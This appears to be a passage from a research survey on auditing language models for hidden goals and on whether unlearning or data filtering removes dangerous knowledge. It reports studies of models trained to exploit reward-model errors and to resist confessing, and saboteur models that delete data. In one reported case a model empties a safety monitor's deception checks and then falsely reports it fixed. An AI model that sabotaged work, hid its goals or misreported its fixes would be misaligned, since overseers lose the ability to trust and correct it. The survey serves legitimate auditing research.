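The three winning teams all found the synthetic documents, which made up 0.01 percent of one collection of training text. Someone reading that collection at random would need about 7,000 samples for an even chance of finding one. Once the teams had found the documents, the rest was easy, because the model would list all 52 errors when asked directly about the Oxford study.

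On the first team, one researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The researcher then read through the features active at the full stop and, after almost 200 of them, found one whose strongest examples were the synthetic documents. The second team first chatted with the model and noted its strange behaviours. It eventually listed them in a prompt, and the eighth most active feature led to the documents.

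The third team used *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it. The team began the answer with what looked like private notes on what not to mention, generated hundreds of continuations, and noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the data for those words when it found the documents through a made-up name that kept recurring. The fourth team learned that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. But the team could not rule out that developers had trained each odd behaviour separately, and it identified fewer than 15 percent of those behaviours.

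The features gave the teams a lead, but their finding was a coarse, one-sentence description of the model's goal. A feature that responds to text about reward-model errors could just as well belong to a model that knows about the errors and avoids exploiting them, so the teams also needed the documents and the model's behaviour to infer the goal. The strongest evidence that the description was true came from the researchers who trained the model. They had already tested it on errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

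It is also unclear how much the SAE contributed. Marks and colleagues later used the first team's sentence as a query in an ordinary search by meaning, and one of the synthetic documents ranked 20th. That search never uses the audited model, so it can't reveal the model's hidden knowledge. The SAE may have been working in much the same way. However, SAE features for reward-model errors are active as the model writes a chocolate omelette recipe, whereas searching with that recipe finds only more recipes. Two such features were active on 96 and 91 percent of the markers that open the assistant's turn.

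Changing these features also changed the model's behaviour. For some errors, though, amplifying the feature made the model *less* likely to exploit them, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They concluded that interpretability could in principle add real value to an audit, but that more blind trials are needed to show whether it does in practice. Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few to rank the tools.

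### A copy that kept the secret better

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, but replaced reinforcement learning with training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. They released the model. It also exploited errors held out of training, while a version trained only on high-scoring answers generalised less well.

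Questioning worked much less well on the copy, which had been trained to resist confessing. The original model revealed information about the errors in 1.2 percent of samples when the researchers made it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4 percent when it completed a passage about "the assistant" in the third person. For the copy, both rates were nearly zero. An automated interrogator did no better, even when it had been given the secret.

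Even an SAE trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the synthetic documents, had a feature that fired when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimals or recommended a film. The feature was among the 20 most active where the assistant's turn begins, and it also fired on the synthetic documents. In the ordinary model, it mostly responds to chemistry and technology, so an auditor relying on a label written for that model might have skipped it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

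### Comparing tools on 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising only Anthropic's researchers. They taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. They report that the stronger method, which also penalised confessions, cut the confession rate from about 51 to 2 percent in models taught from documents and from 9 to 1 percent in those taught from conversations.

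The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It could make at most ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. This rule is generous because in a real audit somebody would have to find out which guess was right.

| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
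| Chat plus many automatically prompted user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat plus many automatically written prefills | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the same three sampling methods, without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering was one of five tools that used the model's internals. The best two were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and steering with a direction taken from successful confessions. Each did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer directly into words, helped little on any type of model.

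The average effect of the five internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Behaviour taught from | Training against confession | Change in success, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | weaker | about 0 |
| Documents | stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | stronger | −3.8 points |

The best tool overall, text completion with automatic prompts, reached 86.6 and 82.6 percent on the two groups taught from documents. On the hardest group, which was taught from conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A team that tested its tools only on the easiest group would have been far too confident in them.

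An SAE did clearly help in one case. When the agent could only chat with the model, it recognised the model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government helped it ask better questions, and it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with automatic prefilling.

### Why reading the internals adds so little

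Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal good evidence when tested by itself and still not help the auditing agent. One reason is that agents neglect their tools. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Tools can also mislead the agent. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them.

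The third reason, and the one most relevant to the level of detail, is that an agent can have a correct, fine-grained clue and still fail to infer the hidden behavior from it. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The SAE found a directly relevant clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and never suspected the cheating. Chat evidence can fail in the same way. For a model that becomes increasingly peppy over a conversation, Petri's summaries described the escalating enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

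Another explanation is that the auditor may be able to learn the behaviour by talking to the model, in which case an internal tool may seem to help only because it leads to better questions. *Pando* (2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and controls for it with models that give faithful, misleading or no explanations of a hidden rule. When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as every internal method. This is evidence against using an SAE on a model that explains itself honestly, but a model with a hidden goal is unlikely to do that.

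*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found a similar pattern in 163 versions of a model with a planted bias about a patient's sex, age or race. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, the better an auditing agent did without tools for inspecting the model's internals, with a correlation of 0.79. SAE features, honesty steering and the Jacobian lens all improved audits of the race bias, but honesty steering made audits of the age bias worse.

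### Saboteurs that an average concealed

A summary of many conversations can omit behaviour that is obvious in individual ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's exercise with three saboteur models and two benign ones. The saboteurs had learned to damage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide the damage from an audit. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge all five models.

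The auditor identified every model correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for the benign models. In one transcript, a model was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor. It made the monitor's functions for detecting deception return empty lists, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

The automated notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, even for the two saboteurs that the overall summary missed. All five models behaved somewhat erratically, which hid the sabotage in the averages. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.08. The average was too coarse to reveal the sabotage, but a few transcripts were enough to identify it without anyone looking inside the network.

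These results don't extend to a model that sabotages its work carefully. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to detect a model that deliberately underperforms in ways that look like honest mistakes, because an auditor may have to compare its average results across many tasks. A model that recognised the audit might also behave well until the audit ended.

### Agents with descriptions of activations

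Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the Claude 3.5 Haiku model from the 2025 game and gave an auditing agent a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a short text. They trained the autoencoder, and an SAE for comparison, on ordinary text with none of the synthetic documents. An earlier study of auditing agents had found that SAEs helped only if their training data included those documents.

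With the autoencoder, the agent could discover the goal without access to the model's training data, something the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Typically, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the autoencoder's descriptions, some of which linked this to known reward-model biases. The SAE didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for single errors, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model errors in general, so its description was too fine-grained for the question. An autoencoder trained on a later layer had the same problem, as its descriptions often mentioned particular errors but never reward models.

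The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the collection containing the synthetic documents, the search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Agents did better with only that collection than with all the data, apparently because with all the data they searched later stages of training first, expecting a hidden goal to come from there. The autoencoder helped agents connect the odd behaviours they found to one cause, but it did not significantly increase the number they found.

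Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier grading rule that undervalued evidence from the model's internals, so that an agent could win by citing such evidence. The new rule calls for some caution because the autoencoder's descriptions can contain false claims. An auditor would still need to test the goal on new behaviour.

### Are implanted goals too easy to find?

All these success rates are for goals and behaviours that researchers planted deliberately. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a real goal would probably emerge from many sources in the training data and might not be stated in any document. A reader of the blog version of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* remarked on how much the audit depended on that data, and thought much of it might fail if a model acquired its goal through reinforcement learning. One of the researchers replied that documents stating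 the goal were plausibly important for every technique they had tried, including those that only question the model.

AuditBench has the same weakness, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that a goal from ordinary training might not leave. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

The main argument for implanting goals is that researchers can't score an audit unless they know the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues respond to doubts about implanted goals by varying the training, and they recommend against trusting a tool tested on only one kind of model. Implanted goals may be unrealistically hard to find in one respect, because researchers train the models specifically to conceal them.

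Wang and colleagues add that crude training can make internal tools look worse than they are. In 19 models with harmless planted quirks, the logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Some damaged models also gave no reasons when asked, which puts ordinary questioning at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training on preferred and rejected answers, then moving the weights partway back towards the original model. But more realistic models weren't always easier to read. The Jacobian lens revealed the race bias more clearly in models with better medical knowledge, but the bias about sex less clearly in models that were better at conversation.

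Some evidence also comes from flaws that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed this to champagne. The descriptions led them to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. This flaw was much simpler than a hidden goal, and the model wasn't trying to conceal it.

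## What would show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge?

The toy chemistry model gets chemistry questions wrong whenever it classifies the setting as a test. An auditor who tested it for knowledge of dangerous chemistry would conclude that it had none, even though the right answer still scores 1 on every question the model gets wrong. The model would give that answer in everyday use.

"The model doesn't know this fact" can mean that the model does not state it, that the model does not contain it, or that nobody could easily restore it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

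| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not state the fact | Questions in many forms, including jailbreaks, do no better than guessing | One form of question that reliably gets the right answer |
| The model does not contain the fact | Records showing that the fact was never in the training data | The fact returns after training that gives no clue to it |
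| Nobody could restore the fact cheaply | The cost of the cheapest retraining that anyone has found | A cheaper method |

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines what it means for a model to contain no information about a fact. For example, a model contains no information about the World Health Organization's founding in 1948 if its weights would not have been predictably different had the year been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

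A model that refuses to discuss the WHO still contains the date, even though it doesn't state it. One sentence in a prompt may be enough to get the date from a model that has never read it. Even when a model has no information about a fact, teaching it the fact may take little training. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) construct a simple model that has no information about the right answers but learns them in a single training step.

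### Unlearning at three grains

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Much unlearning research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* along with an unlearning method called RMU. Its multiple-choice questions cover subjects close to dangerous ones. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

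RMU changes whole activations. For each token t in a text about the unwanted subject, fine-tuning makes

‖h(t) − c·u‖²

small, where h(t) is the activation at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c is a fixed scale. A second term keeps activations on other texts close to their original values.

This loss doesn't distinguish one fact from another, and RMU may leave the facts mostly intact. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) describes earlier evidence that removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations restores much of the knowledge. This suggests that the model has partly learned to detect the subject and overwrite its own activations. Deeb and Roger add that jailbreaks can still extract information from RMU models when probes find little of it, so a failed probe doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.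 According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of the hazardous capabilities. The survey also reports that unlearning can make words from the forgotten subject act like backdoor triggers, so harmless questions that contain them get worse answers.

Farrell and colleagues tried a finer-grained method. They chose SAE features that were often active in biology texts related to WMDP but rarely active elsewhere, and changed their values whenever they were active. Setting the values to zero was ineffective. In one case study, they had to set a feature for evolution and adaptation, whose highest natural value was about 11, to about −20. The model then chose a wrong answer with more than 99 percent probability.

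Pushing a feature that far gives the model a signal it never produces by itself, so the result is weak evidence that the fact depended on that feature. In one of the two models tested, pushing random directions worked just as well. The side effects on unrelated exam questions were similar to RMU's or worse. The method also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the intervention.

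Later work addressed some of these problems. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) and *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) found that the approach works better when it changes features only in suitable contexts. *CRISP* (2025) fine-tunes the model to suppress the chosen features, so the change is part of the weights.

PISCES (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025, *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*) is the main example of concept erasure in the survey by Barez and colleagues. It edits a model's weights directly. Each MLP neuron has a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream when active. PISCES uses an SAE to split these vectors into features and find the ones that promote words related to a concept, such as Harry Potter. It then makes those features negative and puts the rebuilt vectors back into the model.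 The table gives average results for eleven concepts, as percentages of the original model's score. The retraining used text about each concept with the answers to the test questions removed.

| | RMU, Gemma 2 2B | PISCES, Gemma 2 2B | RMU, Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the concept | 21.8 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Questions on similar subjects | 77.2 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
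| General knowledge (MMLU) | 92.3 | 97.2 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| The concept, after retraining | 79.4 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 65.4 |

On Llama, the two methods are almost equal until someone retrains the model. PISCES also depends on the SAE having good features for the concept, and it did well on golf and baseball but worse on uranium. Editing one fact at a time would avoid this, but a developer would have to list everything the model knows about uranium. One method that edits individual facts cut Gemma's score on similar subjects to 38 percent.

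These questions were open-ended, so a low score mainly shows that the model does not state the answers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, also gave models four options to choose from, which tests whether they can recognise the answer. They left PISCES out of the main comparison because it targets what the model writes and does poorly on multiple-choice questions. CRISP has a similar weakness. After it erased a concept from Llama, the model got 4.8 percent of open questions right but 36.9 percent of multiple-choice ones, where guessing would score 25 percent. Retraining raised the multiple-choice score to 76 percent, not far below the original 84.4 percent.

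The team's own method also edits token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. Llama then scored 29 percent on multiple-choice questions, and only 35 percent after retraining. The method also lowered its score on similar subjects from 92.4 to 76.4 percent. A Gemma model with its knowledge of Harry Potter removed could still describe Prince Harry, but a Llama model with its knowledge of Valentine's Day removed got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film.

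### Retraining on some facts to recover others

If an auditor retrains a model on the missing facts and it then states them, it may have just learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by dividing the facts into five groups of 157. They unlearn all five groups, retrain the model on four, and test it on the fifth. They made the facts as independent as they could, so knowing the date of one event doesn't help with the date of another. If the model can then state dates from the fifth group, it must still have contained them after unlearning.

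They measured the *recovery rate*, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama 3 8B, with settings that reduced the model's other knowledge by no more than 5 percent. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. Retraining restored much of the accuracy on historical dates even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other subjects fell to the level of guessing.

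The results were different for facts the researchers had planted by fine-tuning the model on the birth years of invented people. For these facts, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 percent. That may be close to complete removal, because the questions were multiple-choice and a model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2 percent after the same retraining. Developers who test unlearning only on planted facts will therefore overestimate how well it works on the knowledge they are worried about.

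More recent methods do much better on this test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used it on Llama 3.1 8B. These are their results for WMDP's biology questions, in percent:

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| Disrupting MLP outputs, with filtered updates | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
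| The same, but avoiding the main directions | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

RMU's model regained 64 percent of the original model's margin over guessing, and the best method's model only 4 percent.

The "main directions" are those along which the model's activations vary most. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning usually changes these directions, and that retraining easily changes them back. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

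1 − exp(−kσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. If 100 steps reverse 90 percent of the change in a main direction, they reverse only 2.3 percent in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Reversing 90 percent there would take 10,000 steps.

By this formula, a model that still contained the facts could pass the test because the retraining was too short. The best method's score is therefore better evidence that recovering the facts takes a lot of retraining than that the facts are gone. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the training signal in these minor directions tends to cancel out, so even unlimited retraining could not reliably reverse the changes. If that is true of real networks, the evidence that the facts were removed is stronger.

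A failure on Deeb and Roger's test is easier to interpret than a pass, because facts that return were still in the model. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a pass doesn't prove removal, since a model might hide each fact in a different place, and revealing some would not reveal the others. They tried to cause a false pass in roughly this way by training a model to hide some birth years while still giving others, but retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35 to 83 percent.

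Other studies retrain the model on the forgotten material itself, which measures only how much retraining is needed to recover it. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), one standard method's unlearning score fell from 0.74 to 0.37 after the model relearned from 60 samples, while a newer method's score was still 0.64.

### Models that never read the facts

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead of removing it from the model later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped the documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the total. A more selective version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which used less than 1 percent of the computing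 power needed for training.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could resist. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much computing for a determined attacker. They expect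 good training data to be harder to get, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make.

A developer who filters a fact out of the training data can point to that data as evidence that the model lacks it, rather than having to infer this from the finished model, as with unlearning. The strength of this evidence depends on the filter's accuracy. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that misses 2 percent of the target documents, and more than half of what it removes is harmless. The paper instead proposes confining the unwanted knowledge to chosen weights during training and then deleting those weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) similarly trains one model with removable modules and gets results close to filtering without a separate training run for each version of the model.

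Researchers disagree about how much harder filtering makes it to restore dangerous knowledge. Rosati and colleagues retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*, using the fact that two sets of weights can give identical outputs but learn at different speeds. In their tests, the filtered model's advantage in resisting retraining disappeared or reversed. Their retraining lasted only a few hundred updates, and they limit the conclusion to those runs. But their result means that slow relearning isn't a direct measure of how much knowledge the filter kept out.

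The size of the advantage also varies a lot between studies. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents raised the ratio to 13.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the pretraining text and also trained the model against the unwanted knowledge, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model on medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The side effects on general text were small, but the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than one with filtering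 alone.

Even after a twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the tokens used in the model's pretraining. It is also far less than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two studies measure different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, without learning many medical facts. A claim that restoring knowledge takes a lot of training should therefore state the absolute amount of training and what the restored model could do.

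More fundamentally, filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, and a search tool could supply such a passage. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the text.

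### Single facts or the ability to combine them

Suppose a company doesn't want a model to help anyone copy the secret recipe for its sauce. If the secret is one unusual ingredient, a developer can filter every document that names it out of the training data and ask the model about it in many ways. But a good food chemist could perhaps work out the recipe from published analyses and ordinary cooking knowledge. In that case there is no secret fact to remove, and the danger lies in the model's ability to choose the right facts, combine them and correct mistakes.

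O'Brien and colleagues offer some support for focusing on facts. They suggest that filtering training data works for scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. They contrast this with filtering out toxic text, which has not reliably prevented toxic behaviour. A missing fact can also prevent a model from completing a task if the task requires that fact and it is hard to find or guess.

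The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could still use dangerous facts once they had them, so filtering left much of the ability to work with such material. They reply that if the information is easy to search for, people can find it themselves and the model adds little. That is a good reply if finding the facts is the hard part, but if combining them is harder, the model could help most with the part that filtering doesn't affect.

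The usual tests don't show which view is right. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP's biology questions test factual knowledge and don't directly measure whether a model could help cause biological harm. Deeb and Roger removed questions that depend on skill because their method needs independent facts, where knowing one doesn't help a model guess another. They don't see how to divide an ability like programming into independent parts.

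Average accuracy on facts is also a poor guide to performance on a long task. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right independently 90 percent of the time, it completes the task 35 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, it completes the task 11 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 90 percent of the time. A small loss of knowledge could therefore greatly reduce the model's chance of completing the task, but a search tool that fills the gaps could greatly increase it.

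If the danger lies in particular facts, a detailed explanation is appropriate, with a list of the facts, a test for each, and a record of the model's training data. Such a list won't reveal a danger that comes from combining ordinary facts, just as screening features one at a time can miss a harmful combination. For that, the auditor needs a coarser description of whether the model can complete a whole task with the documents and tools that a real user would have. A harmless task of similar difficulty, like the sauce, can stand in for the dangerous one. If the model succeeds, the claim that it couldn't do the dangerous task depends entirely on its lacking facts that its users can't supply.
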